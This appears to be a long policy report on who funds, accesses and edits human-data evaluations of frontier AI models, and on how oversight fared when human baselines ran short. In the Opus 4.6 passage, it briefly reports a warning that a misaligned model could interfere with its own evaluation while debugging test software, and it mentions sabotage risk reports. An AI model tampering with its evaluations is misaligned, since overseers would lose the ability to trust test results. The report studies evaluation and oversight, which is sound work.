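Opinion surveys are funded for purposes other than AI evaluation. The Pew Charitable Trusts provide most of the Pew Research Center's money, and the US National Science Foundation is the main funder of the General Social Survey. AI researchers get the answers free but have no say in the questions. The surveys will probably be repeated whether or not AI evaluators need them, which is true of hardly any other human data. Companies have paid for much of the work on how chatbots should behave. In 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in public input, and in 2025 it ran its own exercise.

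### Philanthropy

METR depends on donations. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for a joint project with RAND on testing for dangerous capabilities, of which about $17 million was for METR. A year later, METR was seeking around $5 million for each of its three main workstreams in 2026, or about $15 million in total. At that rate, $17 million would last about 14 months, though METR also has other donors. Human baselines could take a large share of a workstream's budget. At METR's latest rates, collecting two successful human attempts at each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would use between a quarter and nearly half of it.

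Donors can afford more than this. Epoch AI's *Funders* records $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, in October 2026. At Active Site's price, that sum would pay for two trials a year for six years. A shortage of donor money therefore doesn't explain why such trials are rare, although a foundation that supports Epoch AI's research may not want to run a laboratory.

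There are few large donors. The Packard Foundation has funded the Active Site trial, METR and the AI Safety Fund. Schmidt Sciences has supported METR and the AI Safety Fund. The investor Jaan Tallinn contributed to the fund and, with Open Philanthropy and others, sponsored RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which includes advice on uplift studies. If one of these donors lost interest in AI, several projects would lose money at once, and evaluators couldn't easily find another donor to replace it.

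METR has become stricter about whose money it takes. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its founder once described METR as open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This shrinks the pool of donors, because those companies employ many of the people who care about AI risk and have money to give. The founder's post also says that fundraising limits METR's recruitment, given what AI companies pay. The stricter rule still seems right for an organisation that assesses the donors' employers.

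Active Site is running another trial, a 2026 study of novices with chat logs, weekly notebook entries and surveys, according to MATS's *Active Site*, an advert from a training programme for AI safety researchers. The advert does not name a funder. One proposed project would use the old and new data to predict how the same participants would have done with a different model, which could produce more results from each grant if the predictions hold up in real trials.

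### Pooled industry money

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 and has received over $10 million from the Forum's four founders and several philanthropists. Its 2025 round gave more than $5 million to 11 of over 100 proposed projects, an average of roughly $460,000 each. Two of the 11 project titles plainly refer to measuring people. Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity with and without AI tools, and Nemesys Insights is running a human uplift study. The Active Site trial cost about as much as four average grants, so a fund of this size can support many small studies or a few trials that large.

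Pooled funding makes sense for data that every developer can use. xAI did not help found the Forum, but it measures its models against the experts' score on the virology test. A company that paid for such a test alone would also be paying for its competitors' evaluations, so each company has a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

The fund also shows how fragile a voluntary pool is. The Meridian Institute, which originally managed the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum, which the main corporate donors founded, now manages the money directly. It plans to spend what remains on narrow research projects and announced no new contributions with that plan. Even the full $10 million would have paid for only about two and a half years of twice-yearly trials.

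### Government institutes and public contracts

UK AISI had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025, far more than METR was asking for. That could cover dozens of laboratory trials, but it also has to pay for staff, computing and research on every other risk the institute studies. METR lists UK AISI among its supporters, so the institute passes some money on.

The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed in 2026 to give the government early versions of their models, with CAISI leading the evaluations. Private evaluators have to negotiate for this early access, but even with it, someone still has to recruit and pay any human participants.

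Government funding is independent of companies but subject to politics. Both institutes had "Safety" in their names until their governments renamed them in 2025, and a new minister can change what an institute studies just as easily. Governments also withhold some results. UK AISI, for example, did not name the two systems whose biological safeguards it compared.

A public contract buys particular work for a fixed term. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, divided among several kinds of risk. METR has a contract to help the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, work out how to assess loss of control. METR says the contract provides a small part of its income but doesn't give its value or length. When such a contract ends, the agency has to hold another competition or let the work lapse. A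 contract to develop methods also doesn't pay for the participants those methods will eventually be used on.

### Companies paying for their own studies

Anthropic paid for its own trials of weapons planning, and OpenAI pays for its own biology bounty, which offers up to $50,000. The bounty is now ongoing, but a company can change or end its own study at any time.

The best argument for this arrangement is speed. A company can test a model before anyone outside has it, remove the safeguards without asking permission, and bring in the engineers who know how to get the best performance from it. Anthropic's 16-hour planning exercises took three or four days, which fits into the weeks before a release. An outside team would first have to negotiate access and raise money. It also seems fair for the company creating a risk, rather than charities, to pay for measuring it.

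However, a company that pays for a study also chooses its questions. Anthropic itself decided what would count as a notable result, and it ran several exercises with no control group. This doesn't imply bad faith, but a company has little reason to spend another million dollars on a larger control group when the likely result is a clearer finding that its model is dangerous.

Companies also decide what to publish. Anthropic has been more open than OpenAI about what its red-teamers found, and some of its published results reflect poorly on its models. But readers can't tell how many studies a company left unreported. If a company ran five trials and described only the two most reassuring, its system card would look the same as if it had run only those two.

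Public registration would address much of this with little effort. Before starting a trial, a company would state the main outcome, the number of participants and the comparison, as Active Site did, so outsiders would know which results to expect. Some details of a biology trial are too dangerous to publish, but the size of the control group is safe to disclose.

The table compares the five arrangements. The entries are judgements based on the examples above.

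| Who pays | Independence from AI companies | Continuity | Speed | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropists | High, except for access | Ends with the grant | Slow to raise, flexible afterwards | Evaluator, within any access agreement |
| Pooled industry fund | Moderate | Depends on new contributions | Slow, because of calls for proposals | Researchers, sometimes after a review board |
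| Government institute | High, except for access | Depends on budgets and ministers | Fast if it receives models early | Government, often with details withheld |
| Public contract | High | Fixed term | Slow to award | Set by the contract |
| The company itself | Low | As long as the company chooses | Fastest | Company |

### Access that money cannot buy

However much funding evaluators have, they can't test an unreleased model or a version without safeguards unless the developer agrees. Active Site needed a version without safeguards, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon also helped design and run its trial.

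METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of models since 2023. Twelve were partnerships with developers. The other three had no company involvement and covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR can also test a closed model as an ordinary customer after its release, but that is too late to affect the release decision.

METR's autumn 2026 agreements with Anthropic covered Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and METR received no payment for any of them. For Opus 5.5, METR had ten business days of access through Anthropic's API. It used that time to test the model's ability to do AI research, and did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds.

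The terms for Mythos 5.1 were similar, again with ten business days, but METR could also see the model's written reasoning. METR (2026) relied mainly on the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and what METR already knew about earlier models, and used its own tests as a supplement. This was sensible given the short time, since METR could hardly have run 212 benchmarks itself, but it means that an independent assessment rested largely on evidence Anthropic supplied.

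Ten business days is enough for automated tests. It might also be enough for a study like METR's eight-hour pilot in November, if the participants were ready to start. It is too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, which took about four times as long.

Government access could be longer. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that a June order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days with a model before release. Earlier drafts had proposed 90 days. Active Site's laboratory work lasted 58 days, so a trial of that length that began on the first day of access would be about half finished after 30 days, while 90 days would have left a month for analysis. With only 30 days, anyone outside a company is very unlikely to complete such a trial before a release.

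METR depends on AI companies even though they don't pay it. It accepts no funding from them but uses a significant amount of free computing credit, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It also relies on them for access. An evaluator that embarrasses a company might get less access next time, and donor money could not replace it. There is no sign that Anthropic has made such a threat, but the incentive to avoid embarrassing a company exists without one. Unpaid evaluations also shift costs from the companies to METR's donors, who paid for its staff when it published evaluations of three Anthropic models between 1 September and 9 November.

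### Who may edit the results

For each of the three models, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR then approved the final text for Anthropic's system card. This meant METR didn't have to put its name to anything it disagreed with, but readers can't tell from the approval what the first draft said.

The timing also followed Anthropic's release. METR (2026) dated its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September but published them on 9 November. By then it had finished a broader assessment of Anthropic based on far more internal information, and it referred readers to that instead.

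Earlier in the year, METR had obtained better terms from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents used inside the four companies. According to METR's posts, collected in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the report. METR also said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether the company had used its power to redact.

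A right to redact is much easier to justify than a right to edit. Companies have real secrets, and some evidence about biological or cyber capabilities would help attackers. Readers can see where a marked redaction removed something, and the evaluator can add whether it mattered, but readers can't tell when a sentence has been edited. The same company accepted both kinds of terms within a year, so limiting the company to redaction is clearly workable, at least for a large assessment with several months for negotiation.

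### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring human data. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. Companies can sign the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The Code lists human uplift studies as a suitable method, but it also lists benchmarks, red-teaming and simulations, so a signatory can choose those instead. It doesn't list human baselines, although many benchmarks are hard to interpret without them.

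Under the Code, signatories should generally update their safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Luca Righetti proposed the same interval for trials, but a company can update a report without recruiting anyone. RAND wrote suggestions for designing and documenting uplift studies, partly for companies subject to the Act, but they are only advice, and RAND called them preliminary.

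US commitments are weaker. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities, including in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether their controls work. A board committee is to receive the auditors' reports. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

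*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to hire an auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Auditors could therefore spend their first month without agreed minimum standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

An auditor could do this job without any fresh human data. Suppose a company has a rule to add safeguards once a model gives novices substantial help with biology. The auditor can confirm that the company ran its tests, compared the results with its threshold and followed the rule. But if the tests compare novices using the model with a control group from 2025, the company may have followed its rule and still be wrong about how much the model helps. A good auditor would ask how old the human data are, but the accord does not require anyone to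 ask, and the auditor works for the company that would have to pay for new data.

None of these rules requires anyone to renew human data on a schedule or says who should pay for it. Congress could change that in the United States. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from Senators Young and Cantwell, would establish AI standards, metrics and evaluation tools. Evaluation tools need people to calibrate them, so the bill's usefulness for renewing human data would depend on whether it paid for participants as well as software.

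### Proposals for steadier funding

The simplest proposal is to make pooled contributions regular. If the six companies that signed the accord split the cost of two trials a year equally, each would pay about $630,000. Committing for several years at a time would let a team keep its laboratory staff between trials. The companies already plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, and they could arrange this at those meetings without waiting for a law.

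A pooled fund with regular contributions should have a separate board, with no seats for contributors, to choose the studies and decide on publication. Companies would still need a chance to flag information that could help an attacker. The fund could adopt the rule used for METR's four-company report, which let companies withhold such information without rewriting the conclusions.

A compulsory levy would be harder for a company to abandon. In April 2025, Britain replaced voluntary donations from gambling companies with a levy, a fifth of which goes to research on gambling. If an AI levy charged a fee for each model tested, companies would have a reason to have fewer models tested. Basing the levy on revenue or computing power would avoid this problem and spare small developers, for whom $630,000 is a lot of money.

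A levy needs legislation, which is slow, and the government can later spend the money on something else. The White House accord creates no legal duties, so an American levy would have to start in Congress. Voluntary contributions are a more realistic source for the next trial or two, while a levy is better suited to funding a permanent team after initial enthusiasm fades.

Neither would help much without access. Even a well-funded team could run only short studies in ten business days, and it could not run a useful biology trial without a model whose safeguards are off. METR staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. METR has also published a proposal for how developers could work with it to produce and share evidence about risk. A funding agreement could include terms like these from the start. For a laboratory trial, that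 means at least eight weeks of access, a version of the model with its safeguards off, and no right for the company to edit the results.

Funders also have to provide money for human data before anyone knows which model will need testing, because setting up a laboratory trial takes far longer than releasing a finished model. Part of any fund should therefore pay to keep a laboratory and a list of willing participants between trials, which project grants rarely cover.

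## What happened to oversight when human data ran short

Companies still release models when human data run out. Without current human data to compare a model with, companies and their evaluators can keep using the old data, rely on judgement or inside information, or assume that the danger is present. Between 2025 and late 2026 they did all three, sometimes for the same model.

### Time horizons above 16 hours

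On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public time-horizon page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models, and most of those had no measured human completion time.

No release decision depended directly on these figures, because METR publishes time horizons only for models that are already public. But other assessments use them. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) includes the horizons of four Claude models in its background evidence.

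METR kept using the old suite, with the warning attached, and listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models with no time horizon. Saturation may be why, but METR also says that it has limited capacity, that one evaluation typically takes at least a week or two, and that it publishes an estimate only when it can stand behind it. A reader can't tell which of these reasons applied to GPT-5.5. METR had added no further models to the page by the start of September.

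METR published results from a new suite on 20 November, 28 weeks after the warning. Kinniment and colleagues used the suite to measure a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would have grown by a factor of about 3.5 in those 28 weeks.

Some of the new tasks are open-ended and have no automatic score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

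For tasks like the first, METR needs human graders more than human completion times. Graders let it test judgement, which timed, automatically scored software tasks mostly miss. However, outsiders would find it harder to reproduce a grader's verdict than a timed attempt, especially when the graders are the evaluator's own staff.

### A staff survey for Claude Opus 4.6

In early 2026, Anthropic had a capability threshold for models that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Crossing it would have required further safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that earlier models fell short of the threshold, partly because they scored low enough on a set of research tasks. In its February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it reported that the model had roughly reached the scores beyond which the tasks could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the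 threshold. No test compared the model with a junior researcher over weeks of real work, so Anthropic had to decide without one whether the model had crossed it.

Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's impressions of Opus 4.6 and on a survey of 16 employees. According to the model's system card, none of the 16 believed that it could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job with current or near-future tools. Some thought it might with much better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and take many steps. An experimental scaffold had more than doubled the model's performance on one test, which gave this view some support.

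METR later reviewed the survey and found that it could support very few conclusions. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the result would have been the same unanimous no.

The answers were not unanimous at first either, as five of the 16 chose something higher. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One never answered the actual question, but Anthropic still counted this person as a no. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But following up only with people who gave worrying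 answers can only make the result more reassuring.

The wording may have had the same effect. The survey's title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended using more neutral wording, surveying more people, and either adding an option for a chance below 1% or letting respondents give any percentage.

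A larger sample would have helped somewhat. If a share $q$ of Anthropic's researchers thought the model met the threshold, the chance that none of 16 randomly chosen ones would say so is

$$(1-q)^{16}$$

If a share $q$ of researchers disagree, the chance of a unanimous no from 16 people stays above 5% until $q$ reaches about 17%, so the result is compatible with one researcher in six disagreeing. A larger survey would still measure only what employees believe. METR doubted that employees could judge this accurately, because developers in its first productivity trial had badly misjudged AI's effect on their own speed.

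Anthropic judged, partly from the survey, that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but it also did much of what it would have had to do if the model were above it. It had promised to write a sabotage risk report, an assessment of the danger that a model might work against the people using it, for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. These reports would meet the standard for models above the threshold, so that compliance wouldn't depend on subjective judgements about whether a model had crossed it. Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 report shortly after the model's launch, and the security standard that the threshold also required was already in place. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the report and thought it generally presented its evidence clearly.

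The survey was also the main evidence in the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. In May, METR (2026) agreed with that section's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. METR agreed because of its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a field of research during months of public use. The evidence from public use did not exist when Anthropic made its decision. The decision was probably right, but outsiders could confirm this only after the model had been public for about three months.

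METR also thought the survey asked about too narrow a danger. If AI did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the research direction, it would not have fully replaced any researcher, but progress could still speed up enormously.

Staff time was also short. Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing the model. The company saw little danger in this case, but warned that a misaligned model could interfere with its own evaluation while doing such work.

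### No upper limit for Claude Mythos 5

An evaluation can reassure evaluators about the limits of a model's ability only if the model fails some of the tasks. A model that fails nearly every task that takes an expert more than 40 hours is probably limited to shorter work. If it passes many of the hardest tasks available, evaluators learn only that it can do at least that much.

In June 2026, before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved before, and METR could not set a limit. To do so, it would have needed more hard tasks, which take a long time to prepare.

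METR still had to judge whether Mythos 5 could automate AI research. It used the trend in earlier models' abilities, its observations of the model at work, and a small amount of information from Anthropic. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would require more time, evaluations and information from the developer.

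The observed mistakes are fairly good evidence for this, because someone who misreads instructions will struggle to run a long project alone. The argument from the trend is weaker. METR said the results were consistent with roughly the expected improvement, but a model well above the trend might also have solved most of those tasks. Without harder tasks, METR couldn't tell these possibilities apart, so it needed Anthropic's information to support its reading.

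By September, when METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, information from the company had gone from a small addition to the main source. METR's own tests included an open-ended research project, a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and a set of conceptual arguments. The short testing period may explain why METR relied more on the company as much as the lack of hard tasks does. METR disclosed the change, but readers can't check the company's information as they could check a published test.

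### Redacted evidence about Anthropic's pace

By autumn 2026, nobody had a reliable current measurement of how much faster AI researchers work with AI than without it. METR's attempt to repeat its productivity trial had not produced one, because many developers would not work without AI. Someone still had to judge whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for the acceleration of AI research.

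METR instead used inside information from Anthropic: data on training methods and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts, internal analyses of how much AI was helping, and interviews with staff. The main estimate, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Scripps News reported to a general audience, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

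This is a comparison between two periods, and it has no control group. Progress might also have sped up because Anthropic had more computing power or more staff. Suppose the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused a share $s$ of the increase. Without the extra help from AI, the pace would have been $2 - s$, so AI's own contribution is

$$U = \frac{2}{2-s}$$

AI made research about 1.33 times as fast if it caused just over half of the increase, and twice as fast if it caused all of it. "Most of the acceleration" could mean any value in that range, and choosing one requires a judgement about what Anthropic's researchers would have achieved without the extra help. A controlled trial would have been a better way to estimate the effect.

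Outsiders can't make that judgement for themselves. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions, and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. The redactions are a greater loss for that reason, because other experts might have read the same evidence differently.

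The assessment revealed that Anthropic's public account had been too reassuring. In August, Anthropic had publicly described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version of the same report, where the central estimate was just below 2 but Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. All of these estimates are too uncertain for 1.97 to be meaningfully different from 2, so "roughly 2" would have told readers more than "not yet by a factor of 2".

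METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz supported the idea, although he thought getting the report was worth accepting the redactions.

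### Biology safeguards switched on as a precaution

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft than its earlier models had. It applied them as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Its trial of weapons planning had found a difference too large to dismiss, but the trial was too small to settle the question.

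OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent. It treated the system as highly capable in biology and added safeguards, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies responded to missing evidence by adding protection. They also paid outsiders to attack the new safeguards, which produced more human data of another kind.

The companies kept these safeguards beyond the models they were introduced for. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 in February 2026, and OpenAI made its biology bounty an ongoing programme in July. But Anthropic handled the next threshold up, for more serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, differently. It admitted that the case for ruling out such help was "less clear for Opus 4.6 than we would like" and that it had "a substantial degree of uncertainty", but judged the model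 to be below the threshold, chiefly because experts using it still made critical errors that would have made their plans fail.

Anthropic put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025 because of uncertainty, but did not do the same for Opus 4.6 in 2026. The evidence differed in that the critical errors are a reason to think the later model fell short of the threshold. But only ten people used Opus 4.6 in that trial, and Anthropic said it had limited knowledge of who might attempt an attack and what help they would need. The availability of safeguards was probably also a factor, since a company can act as though a threshold has been crossed only if it has the next set ready.

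Anthropic also changed its safety policy in 2026. Under the third version, it expected to publish a risk report every three to six months, alongside a roadmap of planned safeguards. It still assesses individual models between these reports, but may need little new evidence to do so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concluded overall that the model did not go beyond the company's most capable one on biological weapons and other severe risks. This approach is reasonable if the comparison is sound, and it avoids a new trial for every release. However, any error in the assessment of the more capable model carries over to the less capable one.

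Anthropic's policy had no such rule for cybersecurity because it set no formal threshold for cyber risks. When Opus 4.6 saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations, the company said the tests could no longer track progress or give useful signals about future models, but the policy did not require the company to respond. Anthropic said it was investing in harder evaluations and closer monitoring anyway.

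### An interrupted public survey

The US government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not run its October survey of about 60,000 households, which it uses to calculate the unemployment rate. The Bureau decided it could not collect the answers afterwards, so October 2025 has no official unemployment rate. Economic policymakers had to rely on September's rate, other surveys and private data.

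AI evaluations that compare models with public opinion use other surveys, but those would have the same problem. A researcher who misses a test of a model can often run it later if the model is still available, but nobody can go back to last October and survey people. The General Social Survey is more exposed to a shutdown than Pew's surveys because it depends on federal money.

The US government's institute for testing AI models was reorganised as CAISI in 2025 and was still working with Anthropic a few months later. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card lists red-teaming with CAISI in the biology section and a CAISI assessment in the cybersecurity section. The partnership therefore survived both the reorganisation and the shutdown, but its survival doesn't show whether either event delayed the work or reduced the number of specialists who took part.

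### What outsiders can still check

Old data are the easiest to check, if they are public. METR publishes its analysis code and data for time horizons, so ErnestScribbler could recalculate them under different assumptions in November 2026. But recalculating can't fill in missing human attempts, and a correct calculation from old data can still give the wrong answer about today's models. Outsiders need to know when the data were collected and where they stop being reliable. METR stated that limit in one sentence in its 16-hour notice, and any company that cites an old expert score could also state where the score stops being reliable.

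Judgement is harder to check, but companies that rely on a staff survey could easily fix part of the problem by publishing the questions, the answer options, and the answers before and after any follow-up. Anthropic disclosed in the system card that some employees had first given different answers. But METR had to learn from private correspondence that the lowest option was "<50%" and that one person had never answered the question, though neither fact would help a competitor or an attacker.

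Some inside information really is secret, so outsiders have to trust whoever saw it. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some reason to trust METR, since it found a miscounted answer in the first and overly reassuring wording in the second. In the spring, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the whole review, although it didn't. By November it could only redact, which put METR in a stronger position. Still, readers who doubt METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration can't recalculate it.

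When a company assumes that its model is dangerous, outsiders can accept the decision without checking how dangerous the model is. They still need to check whether the safeguards work, and red-teamers can partly do this by attacking the safeguards on a public model, without seeing the company's internal data. But they can't tell whether the safeguards are strong enough without some idea of the danger. Safeguards that stop a novice may do little against a trained biologist, and only a study of trained biologists would show how much the model helps them.

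### Does a lapse always weaken oversight?

The biology safeguards of 2025 are a clear counterexample, at least if oversight includes control over what a model can be used for. Anthropic gave Opus 4 stronger protection without waiting for proof of danger. The sabotage report for Opus 4.6 is a partial counterexample, because Anthropic committed to it to avoid depending on an uncertain judgement.

METR's November assessment is harder to classify. METR learned far more about Anthropic than a productivity trial could have shown, but everyone else had to accept its conclusion without seeing the main evidence. It is also unclear how much the missing trial influenced METR's approach. METR might have sought the same access anyway, since even a perfect trial with open-source developers would not show how fast research was moving inside Anthropic.

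The effect of a lapse seems to depend mostly on who has to prove what. Anthropic's 2025 rule for biology required the company to rule out danger, so missing evidence counted in favour of safeguards. Its policy had no threshold for cyber risks, so missing evidence about them had no formal consequence. For automated research, the company had to rule out danger but could rely on its own employees' opinions, which made the requirement much easier to meet. A rule that requires a company to rule out danger therefore works only if it also limits what evidence the company can use.

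Precaution can protect the public without anyone learning how large the danger is, but not knowing becomes a problem again at the next threshold. Anthropic could deal with its uncertainty about Opus 4 by moving up to ASL-3. Nine months later, it was again unsure, this time about a more dangerous level of ability, and had a trial with ten people per model to help it decide.
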